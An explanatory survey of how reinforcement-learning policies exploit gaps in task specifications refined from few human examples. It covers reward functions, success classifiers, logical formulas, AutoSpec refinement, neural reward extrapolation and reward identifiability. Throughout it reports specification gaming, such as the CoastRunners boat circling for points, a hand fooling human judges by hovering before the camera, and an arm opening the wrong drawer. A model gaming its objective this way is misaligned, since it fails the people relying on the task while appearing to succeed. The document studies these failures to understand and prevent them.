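# How trained policies exploit the parts of a task specification that human examples never constrained

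## Task specifications, refinement from few examples, and policy training

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, something scores what it did, and an algorithm adjusts the software to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Whatever does the scoring is the task specification. Engineers use this method for robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. In each case, the specification only approximates the true objective somebody has in mind.

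People often correct a specification with a few examples, such as a few dozen demonstrations or some photographs labelled "success" and "failure". The examples determine how the specification scores behaviour that resembles them. Its scores for other behaviour remain more or less arbitrary, but the training algorithm searches through that behaviour too.

### States, policies and returns

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the field with a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse. A state describes the situation at one moment; in their simplest version it is the robot's coordinates on the floor. An action is something the robot can do next, such as move at a certain velocity. Each action leads to a new state with some probability, and the learning algorithm isn't given these probabilities. A trajectory is one run of the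 system, written as a sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ A policy is the rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. Because both the choice of action and its result can be random, a single policy can produce many trajectories.

Suppose now that each step earns a numerical reward $r_t$. The return of a trajectory is the sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

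where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35. Training looks for the policy whose trajectories have the highest return on average.

The same quantity has a second form, which is more useful for thinking about what goes wrong. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ of a policy $\pi$ is how often the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits discounted and the whole thing scaled so that the numbers add up to 1. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the policy's return (scaled in the same way) under a reward function $R$ as

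$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

A policy's return is the average reward over the places it visits. Training changes the distribution of those visits, $\mu_\pi$, but leaves $R$ fixed. An error in $R$ affects the return in proportion to how often the policy visits the place where the error occurs, and has no effect if the policy never goes there. The accuracy of a reward function therefore depends on the pattern of visits, so training can make the same $R$ more or less accurate.

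### Three kinds of specification

A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in each state. For the warehouse robot, it might give plus 1 for a box set down in the right bay and minus 5 for a collision. Whoever writes it has to decide how many deliveries offset a collision and which points along the way to reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues object that the same numbers have to both define the task and guide the learning towards it. A reward function that stands in for the true objective is called a proxy reward.

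A success classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that takes an observation such as a camera image and returns the probability that the task is complete. People use classifiers when success is easy to recognise but hard to program. In *PAKT* (2026), a method for training robots on assembly tasks such as inserting a memory module, the entire reward is 1 if the classifier's success probability exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms to assemble parts of a computer and to whip a block out of a Jenga tower. A classifier's yes or no served as the reward, and a human operator stepped in to correct the arm. The robots reached near-perfect success rates on almost all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice.

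A logical formula judges a whole trajectory true or false. For the warehouse robot, with $g$ for the target location and $o$ for an obstacle, Jothimurugan and colleagues write

$$\text{Eventually } g \;\wedge\; \text{Always } \neg o,$$

which means: reach the target at some point, and never hit an obstacle. Training then looks for the policy most likely to make the formula true. Formulas can express some tasks that step-by-step rewards can't. Take "go to the loading bay and come back". Whether a step down the corridor is progress depends on which leg of the trip the robot is on, and a reward computed from the current state and action alone contains no record of that. Where there is a fixed time limit, though, any formula converts into a score for the finished trajectory, 1 if the formula holds and 0 if it doesn't, so one can discuss all three kinds of specification together.

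A formula that contains the symbol $g$ requires some way to determine whether a given state counts as $g$. The tutorial, like most of this literature, assumes that one can evaluate every such symbol in every state. On a robot with a camera, the obvious way to do so is with a classifier trained on examples. The formula is then only as reliable as that classifier, even though it looks more trustworthy because a person can read it.

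### The refinement loop

Few people write a good specification at the first attempt. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% of them had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers also asked 30 experts to train an agent in a tiny grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has to keep itself fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task. They tended to rate each situation by how good it looked on its own, whereas a learning algorithm adds the ratings up over time. If the reward function gives the agent as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed, the best policy is to walk to the water and drink for the rest of the run.

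Designers refine a task specification in a loop. They write it, train a policy on it, and inspect what the policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives an example from traffic control. A designer who wants traffic to flow rewards the average speed of the vehicles, and the trained vehicles may then block the on-ramps to a highway. In the manual version of the loop, the designer sees this, edits the reward function to remove the incentive, and trains again.

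Alternatively, the designer collects a few labels and lets an algorithm make the change. A label can be a demonstration, which is a trajectory in which a person performs the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues started training their robot arms with 20 to 30 demonstrations per task. A label can also be a comparison, which records which of two trajectories a person prefers, or a success mark, which is a yes or no about a single outcome. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained robots to shelve books and drape cloth by periodically showing a user an image and asking whether it showed success. They asked 25 to 75 such questions per training run, which collects tens of thousands of states, so the user labelled roughly one state in a thousand.

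An algorithm can then change the specification by training a classifier further on the newly labelled images, by refitting a learned reward to the comparisons, or, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, by keeping the handwritten reward and adding a learned correction. Each of these is a refinement, meaning a change to a specification in light of examples. Logicians use the word more narrowly. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) apply it only where every trajectory that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one.

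The last step is retraining, and the loop can then start again with the new policy. Chatbot training follows the same pattern. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide it into collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimizing the policy against the reward model. They note that developers repeat these steps in practice.

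The number of rounds of specification and training varies a lot, and in robotics there is often only one. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers usually train a visual success classifier before the robot starts practising and then leave it fixed, even when later human confirmations of success reveal some of its errors. Their system uses those confirmations to update the classifier. Without such updates, a small set of examples collected before the policy existed has to cover everything the policy will ever try.

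### Covered region and specification gaming

The covered region consists of the states and trajectories close enough to labelled examples that the labels determine the specification's output. Its border is fuzzy because a label's reach depends on how the model generalises. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of a shelved book will probably handle the same shelf from a slightly different angle, but might fail with the lights off.

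A classifier returns a probability for any image, including images unlike anything in its training data. Singh and colleagues point out that a policy can reach states that produce such images and receive a false "success" from the classifier. The only sure protection is a set of negative examples covering the entire state space, and no one has such a set. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy reward leaves a similar gap. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some known policy visits, but the two may differ by any amount where that policy rarely or never goes. In their traffic simulation, average speed tracks commute times well as long as the cars drive roughly as people do.

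Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the specification while failing the true objective. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples when they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020). The best known is from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

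Nobody had labelled anything in that case, and Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles. Refinement rests on the same hope, and they were probably right about that lagoon. But in the same post they warn that a neural network extrapolating a reward to new situations may assign high reward in "unnatural" regions that correspond to no sensible goal. Feedback about the lagoon removes the high reward there, but the network's extrapolation still determines which other places get high reward.

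Policies can exploit rewards learned from data. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the arm failed the task and opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead trained on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose about as much and wrong-drawer failures showed no clear change, so the learned reward caused the increase in those failures.

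Gaming also has other causes, such as incorrect labels, that need different remedies. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human judges. Labelling a wider range of cases would not have helped, because the judges saw the behaviour and misread it. Gaming is harder to notice when every label is correct and the problem is in cases that have no labels.

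### An invented delivery robot

Here is a made-up example of that case with round numbers. A delivery robot has 1,000 possible routes, and training picks one of them. People have labelled a few routes, and the 100 routes that lie near a labelled one form the covered region. One of these 100 has a true value of 1 (the parcel arrives quickly and intact), and the other 99 have a true value of 0.5. The remaining 900 routes have a true value of 0.

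The training algorithm has access only to a learned score for each route, which equals the route's true value plus a random error. Each route's error is drawn separately from a normal distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation, or typical size, of the errors is 0.1 on covered routes and 1 on uncovered ones.

| Routes | How many | True value | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
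| Covered, best | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Covered, ordinary | 99 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Uncovered | 900 | 0 | 1 |

The score is not biased towards strange routes, because its errors are as likely to be too low as too high everywhere, but it is less precise where there are no labels. The example is harsher than a real city in one way, because every step outside the covered region is a loss, whereas a real city would have some good routes that nobody had labelled.

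What happens when training maximizes a score like this one, and what prevents the harm?

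## What a refined specification says about behaviour nobody labelled

In the delivery example, random draws set the scores of the 900 uncovered routes. In a real specification, the verdict on unlabelled behaviour may come from what the designer wrote before any examples came in, the shape an algorithm fits around the data, or the way a network happens to extrapolate, depending on the kind of specification.

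Rejecting behaviour because it is missing from the data (a restrictive verdict) can rule out good solutions, while accepting it (a permissive verdict) can let bad ones through.

### How AutoSpec refines a formula

Both kinds of verdict are easy to see in AutoSpec, which Ambadkar and colleagues built to refine logical formulas. AutoSpec runs the current policy, records trajectories and checks each one against the formula, without using human labels. It is still a good first example because you can draw its rules for unseen states as shapes. The same rules would produce the same kinds of shapes if a person marked each trajectory as a success or a failure instead.

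AutoSpec works on formulas in SpectRL, a language with four constructions. The simplest is "achieve $b$", where $b$ is a condition on a single state, or equivalently the set of states that meet it. A trajectory satisfies "achieve $b$" if at least one of its states lies in $b$. It satisfies "$\phi_1$ ensuring $b$" if it satisfies $\phi_1$ and all of its states lie in $b$. It satisfies "$\phi_1 ; \phi_2$" if it splits into a first part that satisfies $\phi_1$ and a second part that satisfies $\phi_2$. It satisfies "$\phi_1$ or $\phi_2$" if it satisfies at least one of the two formulas.

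Any such formula converts into an abstract graph in which each vertex is a set of states and each edge carries a set of safe states. In one example, Jothimurugan and colleagues send their warehouse robot from region A to region B through either of two corners, C1 or C2, without touching an obstacle. The graph's four edges run from A to C1, A to C2, C1 to B and C2 to B. The task on each edge is to reach the next region without leaving the safe set. The learning algorithm trains a separate policy for each edge, estimates how often it succeeds, and picks the path with the highest product of success rates. In this warehouse there is no direct way from C2 to B, so the best path goes through C1.

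AutoSpec acts on an edge when its policy's success rate is below a threshold. Each edge has a starting region, a target region and a safe region. AutoSpec samples trajectories and tries four procedures in order, retraining the policy after each one and stopping once the success rate exceeds the threshold. Two of the procedures use a convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around a set of points.

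1. SeqRefine shrinks the target and the safe region. The new target is the part of $b$ inside the hull of the states in $b$ that trajectories actually reached. The new safe region is $c$ minus the hull of the last $k$ states of every trajectory that ended outside $c$.
2. AddRefine adds a waypoint. It takes the middle state of each successful trajectory, draws the hull of these states, and requires the robot to pass through the hull on its way to $b$.
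3. PastRefine narrows the starting region. It fits a hyperplane (in two dimensions, a straight line) between the starting states that led to success and those that didn't, and keeps the successful side.
4. OrRefine adds a detour. If the graph already has an edge to $b$ from some other region, OrRefine adds an edge from $a$ to that region, so that the robot can go round.

### The unseen target and the unseen danger

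The two halves of SeqRefine treat unseen states in opposite ways, as an invented floor plan can show. The floor is a square from (0, 0) to (10, 10), with distances in metres. A row of shelves fills the strip $4 \le x \le 5$ from top to bottom, except for a wide opening at $4 < y < 6$ and two narrow gaps at $1 < y < 2$ and $8 < y < 9$. The robot starts on the left. Its target is the square $6 \le x \le 10$, $4 \le y \le 8$ on the right, and the safe region is all of the floor not covered by shelves.

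The successful sampled runs reach the states (6, 5), (8, 5), (8, 7) and (6, 7) in the target. SeqRefine shrinks the target from 16 square metres to the hull of these states, a square of 4 square metres. Two other runs clip a shelf at the lower gap, and no run visits the upper gap. With $k = 2$, the first of these two runs contributes (3, 2) and (5, 1), and the second contributes (3, 1) and (5, 2). The hull of these four points is the rectangle $3 \le x \le 5$, $1 \le y \le 2$, which covers the lower gap.

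| Point | What is there | Before SeqRefine | After SeqRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 6) | Target, never visited, inside the hull | Counts as arrival | Counts as arrival |
| (9, 6) | Target, never visited, outside the hull | Counts as arrival | Doesn't count |
| (4.5, 1.5) | Lower gap, where runs failed | Permitted | Forbidden |
| (4.5, 8.5) | Upper gap, never visited | Permitted | Permitted |

The point (9, 6) may be a good place to deliver a box, but the refined formula rejects it because no sampled run got there. The upper gap is as narrow as the lower one, but the refined formula permits it because no sampled run got there either. The rule for the target is therefore restrictive, while the rule for the safe region is permissive because the original formula still determines the verdict everywhere outside one small rectangle.

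The hull also includes points between the data points. No run reached (7, 6), but it lies between places that runs did reach, so it stays in the target, and it would stay there even if the floor had a hole at that spot. PastRefine's hyperplane covers even more cases, because it divides the whole space and so puts every possible starting state on one side or the other.

Retraining can expose some of these mistakes. Suppose the robot now heads for the upper gap and clips the shelves there. Hitting a shelf counts as a failure under the original formula, so the robot's success rate stays low and AutoSpec moves on to the next procedure. But retraining wouldn't expose an oil spill at (2, 7) that the formula doesn't mention. The robot could drive through it repeatedly without any trajectory ending outside $c$, so AutoSpec would have no failures to draw a hull around.

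### Soundness and its limit

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that AutoSpec is sound, meaning that it always produces a refinement in the logicians' narrow sense. With $\phi$ for the original formula and $\phi_r$ for the refined one, for every trajectory $\zeta$,

$$\zeta \models \phi_r \;\Rightarrow\; \zeta \models \phi,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". The proof goes through the procedures one at a time. SeqRefine and PastRefine replace regions with subsets of themselves, so any run that meets the new requirements also met the old ones. A run through AddRefine's waypoint still gets from $a$ to $b$ without leaving $c$. OrRefine looks more doubtful because it adds paths to the graph, but it also requires both legs of the detour to stay inside $c$. A run that takes the detour has therefore gone from $a$ to $b$ inside $c$, which is what the original edge required.

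This guarantee is useful because a policy that does the refined task also does the original one, however odd the hulls look. But it only relates the two formulas to each other. Suppose the warehouse formula mentions only the robot's position, and the robot has learned to drop the box at the start and drive to the bay without it. That run satisfies $\phi$ but fails the true objective. Refinement excludes the run only if it falls outside one of the new regions, and it probably won't, because AutoSpec draws the target hull around the places where the robot already arrives. The loophole therefore probably survives, and the robot may get better at exploiting it.

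The implication also rules out repairs that loosen a formula. If a person later demonstrates a good delivery to (9, 6), no logical refinement of the cut-down formula can accept it, so the repair requires a refinement in the wider sense.

In the experiments, refinement made tasks much easier to learn. Ambadkar and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds and ran each edge's policy 1,000 times to estimate its success rate. In a grid of nine rooms, a blocked room inside the target region acted as a trap. Restricting the target to its reachable part raised the rate of satisfying the specification from 15% to 85%. In another test, the shortest path led through a narrow passage where the agent often failed. Removing the hull of the last 10 states before each failure made the agent take a longer, wider route and raised the rate from 30% to 75%. On randomly generated layouts of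 100 rooms, the rate for the whole task rose from about 20% to about 60% according to the main text, but the final figure in the appendix is closer to 50%.

AutoSpec needs some successes to work from. On a fixed 100-room task, it raised the success rate of one learning algorithm, which practises the edges more or less one at a time, from near 0% to about 60%. A second algorithm spread its practice over all the edges at once and never succeeded on several of them, so AutoSpec could not improve it. Some of the gains may also come from making the task easier. PastRefine raised the success rate on its test case from 40% to 80% by leaving out starting states from which the agent tended to fail.

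All of these figures are rates of satisfying a formula. None of the experiments included a person who wanted something that the formula left out, so we can't tell from them whether refinement moves a policy closer to an unstated aim or further from it.

### Formulas learned from good examples only

AutoSpec starts from a hand-written formula. One can also learn a formula from recorded behaviour, but often the records only include behaviour that went well. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody can reasonably collect negative examples for a self-driving car by hitting pedestrians.

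Good examples alone hardly constrain a formula. The formula "true" accepts every run, so it fits any set of good examples, and it is as simple as a formula can be. At the other extreme, a formula that accepts only the recorded runs fits equally well, so the learning algorithm needs a second criterion to choose between them.

Roy and colleagues limit the size of the specification and prefer one that accepts as little as possible. They apply both criteria to temporal formulas and to finite automata, which are simpler to picture. A finite automaton reads a run one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of internal states, and accepts the run if it finishes in an approved state. Given a set of good runs $P$ and a limit $n$, the algorithm looks for an automaton with at most $n$ states that accepts every run in $P$. No other automaton within that limit may accept all of $P$ while accepting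 only a strict subset of the runs that the chosen one accepts.

The choice of $n$ matters a great deal. In an invented example, there are two possible actions, "pick up" and "put down", and the only recorded run is "pick up, put down". With $n = 1$, the only automaton that fits accepts every run. With $n = 4$, an automaton can accept the recorded run and nothing else. With $n = 2$, several automata fit and none of them is the smallest. One accepts every run with an even number of actions. Another accepts every run that ends in an odd number of put-downs in a row. Both meet the definition, though neither describes the task anyone would have in mind. They disagree on "pick up, pick up", which only the first accepts, and on a lone "put down", which only the second accepts. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that several solutions can exist, and their algorithm returns one of them.

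For quantities such as speed and angle, the second criterion is usually tightness. In *TeLEx*, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues learn formulas from driving data, and they warn against the standard approach of choosing the formula with the greatest robustness, the margin by which a recorded run satisfies it. Suppose a car starts to turn and its speed falls to 8 within six seconds, and we want to fill in $\alpha$ in "when the car turns, its speed drops to $\alpha$ or less within six seconds". The margin is 0 for $\alpha = 8$, 2 for $\alpha = 10$ and 992 for $\alpha = 1000$. Of these three values, an algorithm that maximizes the margin will therefore choose 1000, a limit so high that it rules out nothing.

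Their system replaces the margin $r$ with a score that peaks just above zero:

$$\frac{1}{r + e^{-\beta r}} - e^{-r}$$

With $\beta = 10$, a margin of 0.2 scores about 2.2, a margin of 2 scores about 0.4, and a margin of 992 scores about 0.001. Negative margins, where the run violates the formula, get negative scores. Maximizing this expression gives a formula that the data only just satisfy. Jha and colleagues applied this to 221 seconds of recorded driving and obtained the rule that speed must not exceed 22.01 while the steering angle is larger than 0.2 in either direction.

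A car that takes a bend at 23 breaks this rule, though the recording contains no evidence that 23 is dangerous. The learned formula restricts speed in bends but almost nothing else. It doesn't limit speed on a straight road or the distance to the car in front, and it couldn't have, because a person has to supply its template and the system only fills in the numbers. The user had even confined the answer in advance to between 15 and 25.

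*Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) has a case where the choice of template matters more than how tightly it is fitted. The data are 20 trajectories down a corridor, 10 on each side of an obstacle, and the templates describe rectangular boxes that the robot must stay inside. A box that contains trajectories from both sides also contains the obstacle, and tightening the box cannot cut a hole in it. AutoSpec's hulls have the same problem.

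### How neural rewards extrapolate

We can work out by hand what verdict a hull or a template gives on a new case, but we can't do this as easily for a neural network trained as a reward or a success classifier. Training adjusts the network until its outputs fit the labels. This objective doesn't constrain outputs away from the training data, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) observes, so something else must determine them, such as the design of the network. Suppose the labels give a reward of 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. The functions $x$ and $\sin(\pi x / 2)$ both fit exactly, but at $x = 11$ the first gives 11 and the second gives −1. A network whose design favours straight lines will end up near the first.

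A network's random starting weights also affect its behaviour. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) analyses a simplified mathematical model of a very wide network. Two predictors built from independent random draws of its internal weights have indistinguishable error on data like the training data, but can differ when the inputs shift.

The same thing happens in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the 25 had nearly the same accuracy. For the smallest size, accuracy at picking the summary that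 people preferred was 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 candidate outputs, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time.

That figure alone would be weak evidence, since tiny differences in score can reorder 16 similar candidates. A second comparison is stronger evidence. The output that one reward model scored highest got significantly lower scores from models from other pretraining runs than from models from the same run. The gap remained in larger models. All of these models were trained on the same human preferences, so the preferences can't have produced it.

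Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and this starting point can also push scores in a consistent direction. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to a question. For "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found the same leaning in the original language models, before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models, the leaning was hard to remove with more data.

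People can disagree about which answer is better, and preference data presumably contain little that would settle it. For training, it matters more that these differences are systematic. In the delivery example, each uncovered route had its own independent error, whereas here the choice of base model shifts the scores of a whole family of answers together.

Designers can also settle the open cases deliberately with a regularizer, a term in the training objective that favours some models over others regardless of the labels. Reward models trained on comparisons need one because the probability they predict that people prefer answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ depends only on the difference $r(y_2) - r(y_1)$. Rewards of 3 and 1 therefore make the same prediction as rewards of 1 and −1, about 88% in favour of the first answer, and comparison data cannot distinguish them. Eisenstein and colleagues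 add a small penalty on the square of the two rewards' sum, which favours 1 and −1. In the reward repair of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a similar term pulls the learned correction towards zero, so unfamiliar behaviour keeps roughly the score that the handwritten reward gave it. By contrast, other methods build a safe set from demonstrations, which excludes any behaviour nobody demonstrated.

| Kind of specification | Verdict on the unseen | What sets it |
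|---|---|---|
| Refined formula, target region (AutoSpec) | Rejected outside the hull, accepted inside it | The hull of the states that runs reached |
| Refined formula, safe region (AutoSpec) | Permitted wherever the original formula permitted it | The original formula |
| Formula learned from good examples | Rejected beyond the observed range of whatever the template mentions, accepted in every other respect | The template or size limit, then tightness |
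| Neural reward or success classifier | Could be high or low | Network design, random seed and pretraining |
| Handwritten reward with a learned correction | Close to the handwritten score | The original reward, through the regularizer |

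## When examples leave the right reward undetermined

Hulls, templates and random seeds all determine how a learned reward scores behaviour nobody labelled, and many of those scores are wrong. Some of these errors are harmless because they don't change which policy training produces. Understanding why the examples left the reward undetermined helps us tell which errors matter.

Examples can leave the right reward undetermined for three reasons. The kind of data people collect may be unable to determine it, however much they collect. They may have collected too little. Or the labels may cover everything that matters in one environment, but not in another that the robot later moves to.

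### Rewards that no amount of data can tell apart

Partial identifiability means that several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a general method for working out when this matters. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes the true reward and returns everything the source could reveal about it, which for demonstrations is the demonstrator's whole policy. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the data cannot distinguish the two rewards. So $f$ sorts all possible reward functions into groups, and unlimited data identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member it is.

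An application, such as finding an optimal policy, is also a function of the reward, $g$, and it sorts rewards into groups of its own. Two rewards belong together if they lead to the same result. The data are good enough for the application if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2),$$

which means that each of the data source's groups fits inside one of the application's groups. Doubling every reward, for example, makes no difference to someone who only wants the best policy, so that person can tolerate data that leave the scale open.

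Skalse and colleagues describe the groups by listing the changes one can make to a reward without changing the data. Potential shaping is one such change. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with zero for states where a run ends, and replace the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The robot gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when it arrives at $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ on the next step. Discounting multiplies that loss by $\gamma$, so it cancels the gain. Only the term for the starting state remains, so every run from $s_0$ has its return shifted by $-\Phi(s_0)$. Masking is cruder and lets the rewards on a chosen set of steps take any value.

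In an invented warehouse, a robot starts at the dock and can go through the corridor to the bay or through the lobby to the garden. The run ends in either place. The warehouse also has a cellar with a door to the bay, but the robot cannot enter the cellar. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

| | True reward | After shaping | After masking the cellar | Another reward that fits optimal demonstrations |
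|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock to corridor | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor to bay | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Dock to lobby | 4 | 4 | 4 | −82 |
| Lobby to garden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cellar to bay | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Return through the corridor** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Return through the lobby** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The shaped column uses $\Phi = 5$ for the corridor and zero elsewhere. This adds a bonus of 4.5 when the robot enters the corridor and cancels it when the robot reaches the bay.

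### What comparisons and demonstrations determine

Suppose people compare whole runs, and prefer run 1 to run 2 with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the true returns and $\beta$ is a known number that says how reliable people are. With unlimited data we know this probability for every pair, and we can solve for the difference in returns. If $\beta = 1$ and people prefer the corridor run 99.3% of the time, the difference is 5. Comparing every run with one fixed run gives all the returns, up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons determine the reward up to potential shaping, with the same $\Phi$ for every starting state, and a mask on steps the robot can never reach. If people also compare fragments of runs, down to a single step against no step at all, even the shaping goes away.

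Demonstrations reveal less. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and, where several actions are equally good, takes each of them some of the time. A reward then fits unlimited demonstrations exactly when one can give every state a value $\Psi(s)$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action. In the states the demonstrator visits, equality must hold for the actions it takes there and for no others. In all other states it must hold for at least one action, but any action will do.

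The last column of the table satisfies this. The demonstrator always takes the corridor and never visits the garden, so a learned reward may value the garden at 100 or at a million, as long as leaving the visited states does not become optimal. The dock is worth 9 along the demonstrated route, so a garden worth 100 requires a penalty on the step into the lobby. A reward of −82 for that step is low enough, because $-82 + 0.9 \times 100 = 8$. If the step keeps its true reward of 4, the garden has to be worth less than about 5.6.

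*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward that gives the same number everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it could explain any demonstration. The theorem excludes that reward here because it assumes that an indifferent demonstrator would sometimes have gone through the lobby. Without that assumption about ties, optimal demonstrations may not even determine which policies are optimal, as Skalse and Abate show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

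### Why most of this ambiguity is harmless

The corridor is the best route in every column of the table. With unlimited data and a fixed environment, most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues examine are enough to find an optimal policy. Shaping shifts the total reward of every run from the same start by the same amount. Masking an unreachable step changes nothing, because no policy visits it.

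In the boat race, the boat could reach the lagoon, so unlimited comparisons would have included many between circling there and finishing the race. If people had judged those runs by the true objective, no reward that fitted the comparisons could have scored circling higher. Ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data therefore doesn't explain this case of specification gaming, although "the data don't determine the reward" sounds like the explanation.

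One surprising exception is a labeller who never makes mistakes. Suppose a robot can choose between a certain reward of 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0. The gamble is better, because it is worth 5 on average. If the 10 were a 7, the gamble would be worth only 3.5, and the certain reward would be better. A perfect labeller ranks the three outcomes in the same order either way, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether the robot should gamble. A labeller who errs according to the formula above, with $\beta = 0.5$, prefers the best outcome to the certain one about 95% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second, so we can infer the size of the gap from how often the labeller errs. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on people making mistakes in exactly the assumed way, which real labellers are unlikely to do.

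I would add a second qualification to "harmless" if training falls short of the optimum, as it usually does in practice.

 

The theorems about optimal demonstrations guarantee only that the top of the ranking is correct. Suppose a third route, through the yard, has a true return of 6, but a learned reward that fits the demonstrations gives it 1. A policy that never discovers the corridor during training will then take the lobby, which has a learned return of 8, even though the yard has a higher true return. Skalse and Abate prove that the learned and true rewards can disagree in this way in every environment except the most trivial, which has one state and two actions.

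So the harm comes mainly from changed environments and from having few examples.

### What a change of environment reopens

In the simplest change, somebody opens a door to the cellar. The masked reward of 1,000 was harmless while the robot couldn't get in, but now it outweighs all the other rewards.

Trouble can also arise when every place stays reachable and only the probabilities move. Suppose that when the robot chooses "enter the corridor", it ends up at the bay 90% of the time and falls down the stairs 10% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the bay and 0 for the stairs, so the action is worth 0.9 on average. A reward of −8.2 for the bay and 82.8 for the stairs also averages 0.9. Demonstrations can't separate the two, because a policy depends only on the average. In a new building where the robot falls 20% of the time, the true average is 0.8, but the other reward gives

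$$0.8 \times (-8.2) + 0.2 \times 82.8 = 10.$$

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Their transfer theorem shows that the example works for any target number. For any true reward and any two sets of transition probabilities, we can choose any value for each action whose probabilities differ between the two sets. Some reward then matches the true one on average in the old environment and averages exactly the chosen values in the new one.

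This freedom disappears if the reward may depend only on the current state and action, not on the next state, because there is then nothing to redistribute. Whether that restriction is reasonable depends on the task. It would be strange here, since the person presumably cares whether the robot reaches the bay or falls down the stairs. Limiting the size of rewards also helps. When ten percentage points of probability move from one outcome to another, the average reward changes by a tenth of the gap between their rewards, so a small change in the environment can shift the average a lot only if the rewards are very large.

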